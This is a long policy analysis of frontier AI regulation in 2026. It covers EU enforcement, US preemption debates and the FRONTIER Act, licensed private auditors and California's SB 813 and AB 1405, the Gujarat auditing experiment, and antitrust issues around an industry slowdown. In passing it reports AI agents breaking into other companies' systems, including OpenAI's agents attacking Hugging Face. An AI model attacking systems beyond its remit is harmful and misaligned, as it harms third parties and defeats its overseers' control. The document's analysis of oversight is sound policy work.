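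By early December the Commission appeared to have fined no provider and restricted no model under these rules, but four months is too short to conclude that it never will. The Commission began investigating Google under the Digital Markets Act in March 2024 and took more than two years to impose a fine. At that speed, it would often punish companies for models they had already replaced.

The Commission still depends heavily on what companies report about themselves. According to etailment, it is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models directly. Until these are ready, officials can compare a company's answers with its other documents, but they will struggle to tell whether its test results are right. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may provide evidence missing from companies' reports.

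### Should federal law replace state law?

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Congress can use it to set a ceiling, so that no state may demand more, or a floor, so that states may add stricter rules. If a federal law required companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, a ceiling would stop a state from requiring reports within 24 hours, while a floor would allow it. Either would override California's 15-day deadline, because it is weaker than the federal one.

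Opponents of state AI laws first tried to stop them without putting a federal standard in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Executive Order 14365 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the privacy group's reply that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on federal and industry challenges to the original.

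In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would impose safety duties on frontier developers and, in exchange, bar states from regulating AI development for three years. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the existing floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft had support from the software industry, but the co-chairs of House Democrats' AI commission said it could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

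Lawmakers then split the draft into separate bills and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Its Section 9(b) narrowed the preemption to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting, but dropped the three-year limit. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. "New" could be read as covering only laws passed after the federal one, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at statutes such as those in California, New York and Illinois.

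On 19 November, Trahan published a revised summary that made the clause a minimum standard, so stricter state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full revised text was still unpublished ten days later.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the bill since 23 July, when it was introduced and referred to two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote by the full House in December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which probably helps the supporters of a floor, but President Trump could still veto any bill that passes.

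Companies argue that they can't adapt one model to fifty sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how much preemption would speed up adoption.

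The industry's case is weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general. Most of those 1,134 bills had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and New York's act already closely follows California's. The largest remaining differences are in audits and reporting deadlines, which a company could handle by hiring one auditor and meeting the shortest deadline everywhere. The burden would grow if states required incompatible tests or safeguards, but so far the strictest state proposals have failed.

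States also provide some protection if federal enforcement weakens. State attorneys general could help enforce the FRONTIER Act, but if the federal Attorney General sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait. A weak federal case could therefore delay a strong state one. If federal law set only a minimum standard, a state could still sue under its own stricter law.

A federal floor would cause disputes about which law is stricter. A state might require a report within 24 hours but ask for much less detail than the federal government. Congress could avoid many of these disputes by letting states add duties but not remove federal ones. A company that met the strictest version of each duty would then comply everywhere. For frontier safety, this kind of floor seems better than a ceiling while the federal rules are untested.

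### Do binding rules age too fast?

Recent experience supports the worry that laws cannot keep up with frontier models. EU negotiators had to rework the AI Act in 2023 to cover generative models, which had become popular after the Commission proposed the act. It became law in 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models until August 2026. By then, models had gone from answering questions to breaking into other companies' systems. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the act does not take effect until January 2027.

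Defenders of binding rules reply that a law can set a company's duties and leave the technical details to documents that are easier to change. SB 53, for example, lets each company describe its own tests. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to review their minimum requirements for frameworks every year. This is a good answer for tests and safeguards, but it gives companies or regulators more discretion.

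Computing thresholds are harder to keep up to date. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, a dangerous model that took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2028, below the American threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but never lower it, so only Congress could bring such a model within the law. The EU can designate a smaller model if it poses similar risks. That gives companies less certainty but seems the safer design when efficiency is improving quickly.

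### Would rules hand the lead to foreign rivals?

A country that slows its own developers may fall behind one that does not. Representative Erin Houchin, who supports the federal bill, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Her warning is an argument for a single set of rules, but other politicians and companies go further and treat most safety rules as a handicap in the race with China.

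The legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he argues that it depends on three assumptions and rejects them all: that deregulation produces a lasting technological lead, that regulation slows innovation considerably, and that racing ahead makes the country safer overall.

On the first, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He argues that it makes little sense to give up lasting safeguards for a lead that disappears so quickly. More recent results are less favourable to his argument. In September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its index (*Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, 2026). Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its best model on the same index and claimed the lead among models with downloadable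 weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). Even a short lead could be valuable if AI systems speed up AI research, because the leader might then pull further ahead.

Abiri responds to the second assumption by arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage innovation, as he thinks environmental standards did for electric cars. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. A better reason to expect only a small delay is that most duties in the American laws are to write, publish and report, and a company can do much of this work while it trains and tests a model. Chinese companies also have to register their public chatbots before launch, so American companies with reporting duties are not competing with unregulated rivals.

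The third assumption is about what a country gains by winning. Abiri argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, spreads the ability to make biological weapons later, and could eventually leave people unable to control very advanced systems. A country would also lose much of the benefit of moving fast if a rival stole its model weights. His argument about these harms is his strongest, because a country's own unsafe models can harm it whether or not it leads. But it doesn't show that every safety rule is worth having, and a country that fell far behind might face a hostile state with much better hacking tools.

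The foreign-rival objection is strongest against rules that can stop a model for months. If the United States suspended its best model for 90 days while China continued, the delay could put the United States at a disadvantage. The FRONTIER Act limits this disadvantage by making a final order lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary finds, on current facts, that the danger remains. An agreement with China to respond similarly to similar dangers would reduce the disadvantage further, but each country would need a way to check that the other had complied.

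## Can private auditors and licensed private regulators do the checking?

Few officials can examine a frontier model, so private auditors are the obvious alternative for checking whether frontier AI companies follow binding rules. The six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire such auditors, Illinois legislators have voted to require them, and California passed two laws about them in September 2026.

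A regulatory market would give private bodies more power than that. Companies would have to buy oversight from private regulators licensed by the state. Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark first proposed this for AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They give a fuller account in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Anthropic would be a customer of these regulators, so Clark has a stake in how strict they are.

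### How a regulatory market works

Hadfield and Clark want to solve two problems. The first is that officials find it hard to turn a broad goal, such as keeping models from helping terrorists, into tests that engineers can run. The second is that governments therefore tend to leave the details to private standards bodies, which don't answer to voters. That did little harm when engineers wrote safety standards for steam boilers, because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, but people disagree about what makes a hiring algorithm fair. The public also can't easily get hold of the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards and had to agree not to share them.

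In a regulatory market, the government would choose the goals and private regulators would work out how to reach them. For the risk that frontier models help people make biological weapons, it would work like this:

1. The government sets an outcome. It might demand "high confidence" that a model won't make it easier for non-state groups to produce certain toxins. In other fields the outcome could be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
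2. The government licenses several private regulators, which can be businesses or non-profits. A group of experts judges whether each applicant's methods are good enough, and raises its demands as methods improve.
3. By a fixed date, every frontier developer must have a contract with one of the licensed regulators. The developer chooses which one, pays it and can later switch to another.
4. The private regulator writes detailed requirements and tests the developer's models. The government can also authorise it to collect fines.
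5. The government checks the private regulators' results. It can suspend, restrict or withdraw the licence of any regulator that fails.

Under self-regulation, a company writes its own requirements and can rewrite them when they become inconvenient. An ordinary auditor is independent of the company, but it only compares the company's conduct with a standard someone else wrote and reports what it finds. It can't order the company to change anything, whereas a private regulator in Hadfield and Clark's scheme could.

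Hadfield and Clark expect licensed regulators to compete on cost and efficiency rather than on how well they protect the public, since all of them would have to achieve the same outcome. One might develop software that tests models automatically and charge less than a rival that relies on expensive experts. But this works only if the government can tell whether a regulator charges less because it is efficient or because it is careless. Otherwise, companies will have good reason to choose careless regulators.

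The scheme could also make it easier for companies to comply with many countries' rules. If Canada and Japan licensed the same private regulator, a company that satisfied it could sell in both countries, even if the two governments had set different targets. Each government could still refuse to license a regulator whose methods it distrusted.

### What did California enact?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405 on 9 September 2026. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, the organisation Andrew Freedman runs, as the source of Senate Bill 813.

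The enacted text of California's *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must explain which tests and methods they plan to use, and the agency must consider their independence and their staff's expertise. These organisations may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also set up a procedure for suspending or removing organisations for reasons such as misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

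AB 1405 (reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) covers a wider group: anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with California law on AI. From 1 January 2029, these auditors must register with the state. They may not audit their own work or assign someone to examine matters that person was responsible for at the client during the previous 12 months. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond. Licensed accountants can meet most of these duties by following their profession's rules.

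Legislators weakened one of AB 1405's independence rules. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. Unless the agency adds a stricter rule, an auditor could give a client a favourable report and seek a job there as soon as the audit ends.

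The biggest departure from Hadfield and Clark's proposal is that no company has to use an auditor. SB 813 rules out any such obligation under its provisions, and the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The state also sets no outcome that models must meet, and the organisations it approves can't make rules or impose fines. CIO Dive notes that companies could already pay for independent tests before the laws. California has added a way to tell which testers the state considers competent, but it has not created a regulatory market.

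SB 813 originally offered companies a much stronger reason to take part. Under earlier wording in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have chosen private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), which analyzes the March 2025 version, calls this protection "civil immunity".

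The enacted law contains neither immunity nor a presumption. An audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer. The developer can show the jury that it passed an audit, but the hospital can still win by showing that the developer was careless. Failing to meet one of these standards doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

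Dropping the protection probably means fewer companies will volunteer, although customers and insurers may still ask for audits. It still seems the right choice while nobody knows how reliable the auditors will be, because a careless certificate would have made it harder for injured people to win compensation. As late as July 2026, the bill would also have created a state commission on AI standards, according to the California Assembly's *SB 813*, but the final version left the work to the existing agency.

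### When companies choose and pay their checker

An auditor that reports a serious problem may lose the client to a more lenient rival. This risk may lead even an auditor that would refuse a bribe to give the client the benefit of the doubt whenever the evidence is unclear.

Suppose a private regulator has two clients that pay the same fee. One asks it to soften a bad report and will leave if it refuses, so refusing would cost the regulator half its income. If it agrees and the government finds out, it loses its licence and all its income. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected loss from agreeing is 20% of its income, so the regulator earns more on average by softening the report. If it had ten clients paying equal fees, refusing one would cost it 10% of its income, and it would earn more on average by refusing.

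In this example, a regulator can expect to earn more by being honest if the chance of discovery is greater than one divided by its number of clients. This is a problem for frontier AI because there are so few companies. If three private regulators shared six developers equally, each would have two clients, and the government would have to catch more than half of all softened reports. Some regulators would stay honest anyway, out of professional pride or concern for their reputation, but a licensing system shouldn't depend on that.

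Hadfield and Clark suggest that the government might limit each regulator's market share, so that several can survive and companies can switch between them. With only six developers, such a limit would make each regulator more dependent on each client. Private regulators could reduce this dependence by also serving hundreds of smaller AI companies, although a frontier developer would probably still be a much larger customer.

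### What happened when auditors in Gujarat stopped depending on their clients?

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from a two-year experiment on factories in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and reported their measurements to the plant and the regulator. Under the rules, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. At those prices, some auditors were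 probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regulator's Ahmedabad and Surat regions. Duflo and colleagues chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not hire a different one.
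- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

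To compare the two systems, the same colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. The auditors at those plants did not know that their readings might be repeated.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at plants under the new one. This suggests that the false reports were due more to incentives than to the character of particular auditors.

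The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically differ from the average), and the dirtiest plants improved most. Gujarat's regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as closure, for plants far above the pollution limit, so these plants had the most to fear from an accurate report.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Other evidence from the study suggests that the accuracy bonuses helped. Around 30% of plants under each system filed no audit in a typical year, and better auditors can't fix the problem of companies that avoid being audited.

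| System | Must the company have an audit? | Who chooses the checker? | Who pays the checker? | Who checks the checker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the experiment | Yes | The plant | The plant | The regulator, which rarely did so |
| Gujarat's new system | Yes | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of readings |
| Hadfield and Clark's market | Yes | The company, from a licensed list | The company | The government |
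| California's 2026 laws | No | The company | The company | A state agency, mainly after complaints |

California's system looks more like the old Gujarat system than the new one. Its independence rules forbid some obvious conflicts of interest, but the auditor still needs the client's goodwill to be hired again. A ban on fees that depend on the audit's result does not remove this incentive, because the client can still reward a lenient auditor with another contract the next year.

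### Which lessons apply to AI audits?

The changes to how auditors are hired and paid could work for AI. For instance, the six companies in the White House accord could pay into a fund, and a public body could use it to pay auditors and assign them to companies. The assignment couldn't be completely random, since very few people can test a frontier model and some of them already advise one of the companies, but companies would no longer choose their own auditors. The fee would also have to cover the work, because even an honest auditor will miss problems if it can afford only two days of testing.

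Repeating the auditor's measurements is much harder with AI. In Gujarat, two teams could sample the same chimney with the same equipment and expect similar results, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure how dangerous an AI model is. Suppose one team spends a week trying to make a model explain how to produce a toxin and fails, while a second team succeeds after three weeks. The first team may have been lenient, or it may have had less time or skill. The government couldn't fairly cut the first team's pay or withdraw its licence on this evidence alone.

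Judging private regulators by outcomes would not solve the problem, because the worst accidents are rare. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a lenient regulator's clients have a 2% chance. After five years, the strict regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 90% chance. A government that looked only at accidents could hardly tell them apart. The method is better suited to self-driving cars, which have enough minor accidents for officials to compare.

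A second auditor can check whether a frontier AI company ran the tests it had promised, whether it tested the same version of the model that it released, and who could copy the model weights. The auditor can also repeat a recorded test with the same settings. The Gujarat reforms fit this kind of audit well. They are less helpful for deciding whether the company's tests were good enough, which is the question the FRONTIER Act would give to licensed verifiers.

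Surprise checks could also help. Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls properly that day. Similarly, an AI company could give its auditor a safer version of a model than the one its staff use.

Someone also has to act on an honest report. Plants in Gujarat had reason to cut pollution because the regulator received the readings and could punish the plants. Under AB 1405, the auditor must give its report to the client, but the act does not require either of them to publish it or routinely send it to the state. The accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. A company could therefore receive a damning report and do little about it.

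### Are private checkers more expert and faster than agencies?

Hadfield and Clark's main reply to critics is that government is poorly placed to do the checking itself. They doubt that agencies can compete with AI companies for engineers. Even if agencies could hire them, Hadfield and Clark think public employees would have too little incentive to invent new ways of testing models. A law that made every developer buy oversight would give investors a reason to fund testing firms. It would also let non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research, which already test models for developers, hire more people.

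The argument about expertise is fairly strong in the United States, where the federal testing office is small and poorly funded. However, Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need their own technical expertise to judge private regulators. Officials who don't understand a model will struggle to tell whether someone else has tested it properly. The government could still need fewer experts under a regulatory market, since reviewing three regulators' methods and repeating some of their tests takes less work than testing every model.

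Their claim about speed is less convincing. A private firm can change a test within days, but it still has to wait for the government to license it. California has given its agency until 2028 to publish criteria and until 2029 to open the register. The best frontier models will probably have changed several times by then. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the agency expected the register and its complaint system to cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the bill.

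State bodies can also move quickly. Hadfield and Clark themselves note that China had its chatbot tests ready by 2024, the year after it issued the rules they are based on. But it is easier to check what a chatbot says than whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and the tests' effect on the quality of Chinese models is unknown. Britain funds its public testing institute much more generously than the United States funds its own, so the United States lacks public expertise partly because it chooses to spend less.

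Governments could also write standards jointly with industry. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public-private partnership to set standards and a market of auditors to check compliance. This would give officials access to the companies' knowledge, but it would also give companies more influence over the standards, which Hadfield and Clark want to avoid.

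For frontier developers, the most promising arrangement seems to be private testing that companies must pay for but can't control. A public body would assign the testers, receive their reports and repeat a sample of their work. If a thorough audit cost $5 million a year for each of six companies, they would pay $30 million in total, and repeating a fifth of the work would cost about $6 million more. The companies could easily afford both, but the public body would still need enough good engineers to know which tests were worth repeating.

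## How is competition among AI companies kept open?

Regulated competition needs several companies that can build frontier models, but the economics of AI favour a few large ones. Training a model costs the same however many customers later use it. If training costs $1 billion, a company with 10 million customers must recover $100 from each, while one with 100 million needs only $10. The larger company can charge less and still have more to spend on its next model.

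Training costs have risen steeply. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) puts them at about $43,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, $60–100 million for GPT-4 in 2023 and $500 million for GPT-4.5 in 2025. Grogan still thinks that big training budgets no longer protect the leading companies from competition. DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million to train R1, and OpenAI used less computing power for the initial training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. But the DeepSeek figure leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying chips, so a newcomer would have to spend far more. Developers that spend less have come fairly close to the frontier, but in September 2026 the best downloadable model still scored well below the best closed one.

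*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) lists four chokepoints at which large technology firms can hold back rivals: computing power, data, access to models and distribution to customers. A new developer that can't afford its own data centres usually rents computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which also sell AI models. A popular chatbot collects feedback that its owner can use to improve it, and the improvements attract more users. Google can offer its models to people who already use its search engine and phones.

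Cloud companies also own stakes in the developers. Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI, according to the newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*, and Grogan reports that Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by November 2024. Much of this money returns to the investor because the developer spends it on the investor's chips and cloud services. The deals gave OpenAI and Anthropic the capital to challenge Google, but they also give Microsoft and Amazon a reason to favour their partners over other developers that rent their cloud services.

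Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every firm's market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with ten equal firms scores 1,000. Under American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The shares below are for 2025 and have probably shifted since. The cloud figures come from Synergy Research Group, the manufacturing figure from TrendForce, and the model figures from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. Estimates of Nvidia's share vary, and 80% is near the low end. The scores count only the firms named, so the true ones are slightly higher.

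| Layer | Largest firms | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia 80% | 6,400 |
| Contract chip manufacturing | TSMC 70% | 4,900 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | 1,410 |
| Language models sold to businesses | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,770 |

### Should the rules come before the harm?

Antitrust authorities usually act after a company has misused its power. In the Google advertising case, the Justice Department sued in January 2023 and the judge ordered remedies in September 2026. A small developer shut out by a cloud company would probably go bankrupt long before a case like that led to remedies.

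Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, therefore want lawmakers to set rules in advance. They argue that this is possible even though AI changes fast. Models change every few months, but developers still need chips, cloud services and data, and the same few firms control much of the supply. Lawmakers can thus foresee the likely abuses, and waiting gives the largest firms time to gain economic and political power. They borrow three main tools from the law on railways, telephone networks and other utilities.

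Separation bars a company from running two lines of business at once. The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped American railways from carrying most goods made by companies they had a stake in, because a railway could otherwise give its own coal better service than a rival's. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from AI models in the same way.

ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, claiming that the company had undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. A separation rule would make Microsoft choose between its cloud business and its interests in AI models, and nobody would have to prove that the arrangement harmed competition. Such a rule is easy to enforce, but it would cut off investment. Without Amazon's money, Anthropic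 might never have become a serious rival to Google, and the next challenger may need a similar backer.

Equal access lets a company keep both businesses if it serves rivals on the same terms as its own divisions. In the separate case over Google's search monopoly, the court ordered the company to share search results with competitors. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a technical committee told the judge that Google could share them with generative AI companies while blocking "grounding". Grounding usually means letting a model base its answers on documents it has looked up. This is one of the main reasons an AI company would want search results, so a right of access that excludes it can be worth much less than it first appears.

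Charging every developer the same price may not be enough to keep competition open. Suppose an hour of computing costs a cloud company $6 to provide, and it charges every developer $10, including its own model division. An outside developer whose AI service uses one hour must charge at least $10 to avoid a loss. The cloud company can sell a similar service for $8. Its model division loses $2 on paper, but its cloud division earns $4, so the group makes $2. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that equal-access rules are harder to police than rules separating the cloud and model businesses, partly because customers may be afraid to report a company they depend on.

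Interoperability rules make it easier to combine or switch between rival products. For example, changing telephone companies became simpler when regulators let people keep their phone numbers. The judge in the Google advertising case ordered the company to connect its tools to Prebid, an open-source system, and to let publishers export their data, though she refused to make it sell its ad exchange. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that she also barred one Google tool from favouring the company's other tools in bidding, and ordered six years of monitoring.

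A similar rule for AI could let a hospital move its records and customised settings from one model provider to another. Suppose the hospital pays $2 million a year, a rival charges $1.6 million and moving costs $1 million. The hospital would need two and a half years to recover the cost of moving, or three months if the rule cut that cost to $100,000. The hospital would still have to test the new model, because two models can respond differently to the same instructions.

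Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest requiring competitors to train a model together while each keeps its own data. This would help companies with little data, but it could worsen what Corrigan calls a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers make nearly identical products with the same weaknesses.

### Could a regulator set AI prices?

Regulators normally let an electricity company charge enough to cover its running costs, the declining value of its equipment and a reasonable return on its investment. Suppose an AI company has spent $10 billion on chips, has running costs of $4 billion a year and is allowed to earn 10% a year on its investment. If the chips last five years, they lose $2 billion in value each year, so customers should pay $7 billion a year. If the chips are obsolete after two years, they lose $5 billion a year, and customers should pay $10 billion. A regulator who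 misjudged how long the chips would last could let the company overcharge customers by $3 billion a year or leave it unable to replace its chips.

The method also discourages efficiency. If the company found a way to do the same work with half the chips, its allowed profit would fall from $1 billion to $500 million. The product is also hard to define. One kilowatt-hour of electricity is much like another, but a company could meet a price cap on its AI model by quietly replacing it with a smaller, worse one. Price rules would suit rented computing power better, because an hour on a particular chip is a fairly standard product. For cloud services, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest uniform published prices, which a regulator could require without deciding how high they should be.

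### Is the market open enough already?

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre, told the Justice Department in 2024 that fears of lasting dominance in AI were overblown. It argued that having the most data does not guarantee success, since neither Google nor Meta won the early chatbot market. ChatGPT reportedly had 206.7 million visitors in April 2023, while Google's Bard had 19.5 million. ICLE added that free downloadable models let startups enter without paying for the initial training, and warned that keeping Google and Meta out of AI would protect OpenAI from some of its strongest competitors.

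Later figures support part of this argument. According to Menlo Ventures, OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. So the market leader can lose its place within two years, despite the high score for models in the table.

OpenAI's early success is weaker evidence about computing power, because Microsoft paid for much of the computing OpenAI needed. Narechania and Sitaraman also doubt that open models can restrain the largest firms, because running them at scale still requires chips and a cloud. They note that in 2019 Amazon launched a database service based on the open-source product MongoDB and competed with its creators. The leaders in chips and cloud computing have also changed much less than the leading model developers, so the case for setting rules in advance is stronger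 in those two layers.

### When safety rules protect large companies

Binding safety rules can reduce competition. Suppose complying with a law costs every frontier developer $20 million a year for testers, auditors and lawyers. That is 20% of revenue for a company earning $100 million, but only 0.04% for one earning $50 billion. The cost might bankrupt the smaller company but would barely affect the larger one.

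Large companies that ask for regulation may benefit from it, which gives critics a reason to distrust them. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. The critics may be right about who benefits, but a rule can help Anthropic and still prevent a disaster. It is more useful to ask whether a cheaper rule would protect the public equally well.

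Revenue thresholds reduce the burden on small companies. California's stricter duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $20 million cost would be at most 4% of revenue for any company that paid it. But a sharp threshold gives a company with $499 million in revenue a reason to stop growing or sell itself to a larger rival. Lawmakers could avoid this by phasing in the cost. For example, a public fund could pay for the testing and charge each company 1% of its revenue above $500 million, up to $20 million. A company would pay the full amount only once its revenue reached $2.5 billion.

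Thresholds do less to limit large companies' influence on what the rules say. *The “Safety” Cartel* notes that a company that helps define what counts as a dangerous capability can affect when a competitor's model reaches the market. If only the largest developers wrote the tests, they might choose ones that suited their own models or required staff that few others could afford. Smaller developers and outside researchers should therefore have a say in the tests.

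### May rivals agree to slow down?

Antitrust law can also make it harder for AI companies to cooperate on safety. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, without examining their benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits to it. A joint decision to delay better AI models could look like an agreement to restrict output, which courts often treat as harshly as price-fixing.

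In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei proposed that leading developers slow down so safety research could catch up. The first step in his proposal was to give independent evaluators employee-like access to each company, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. He also wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's top lobbyist Chris Lehane replied that his company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

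On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. They want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents, and does not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake. The weakness of the case is that public support for a slowdown is not necessarily an agreement, and each company may lawfully slow down by itself. OpenAI, for instance, had accidents of its own that could explain its pauses. No court appears to have ruled on the claims by early December.

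If there was an agreement, the main question may be whether safety can justify it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case arguably prevents officials and courts from weighing safety against lost competition. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, he argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and that the law protects limits that a legitimate joint project needs. His argument seems stronger for a short delay during a joint test than for a general slowdown.

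A European case shows why officials are wary of safety talks between rivals. Several carmakers worked together on technology to clean exhaust gases, then agreed not to clean them more thoroughly than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI companies that meet to compare safeguards could likewise agree to limit how many they adopt.

American officials mostly think that existing law leaves enough room for cooperation. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, then head of the antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a specific concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber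 threats. By analogy, AI developers could probably warn each other about a new jailbreak, but the statement gives them much less assurance about discussing release dates.

Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells them whether the department intends to challenge a planned project. The letter would not prevent consumers or state governments from suing. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint research projects more protection, including from triple damages, but Holland & Knight considers it only a partial safeguard for a slowdown.

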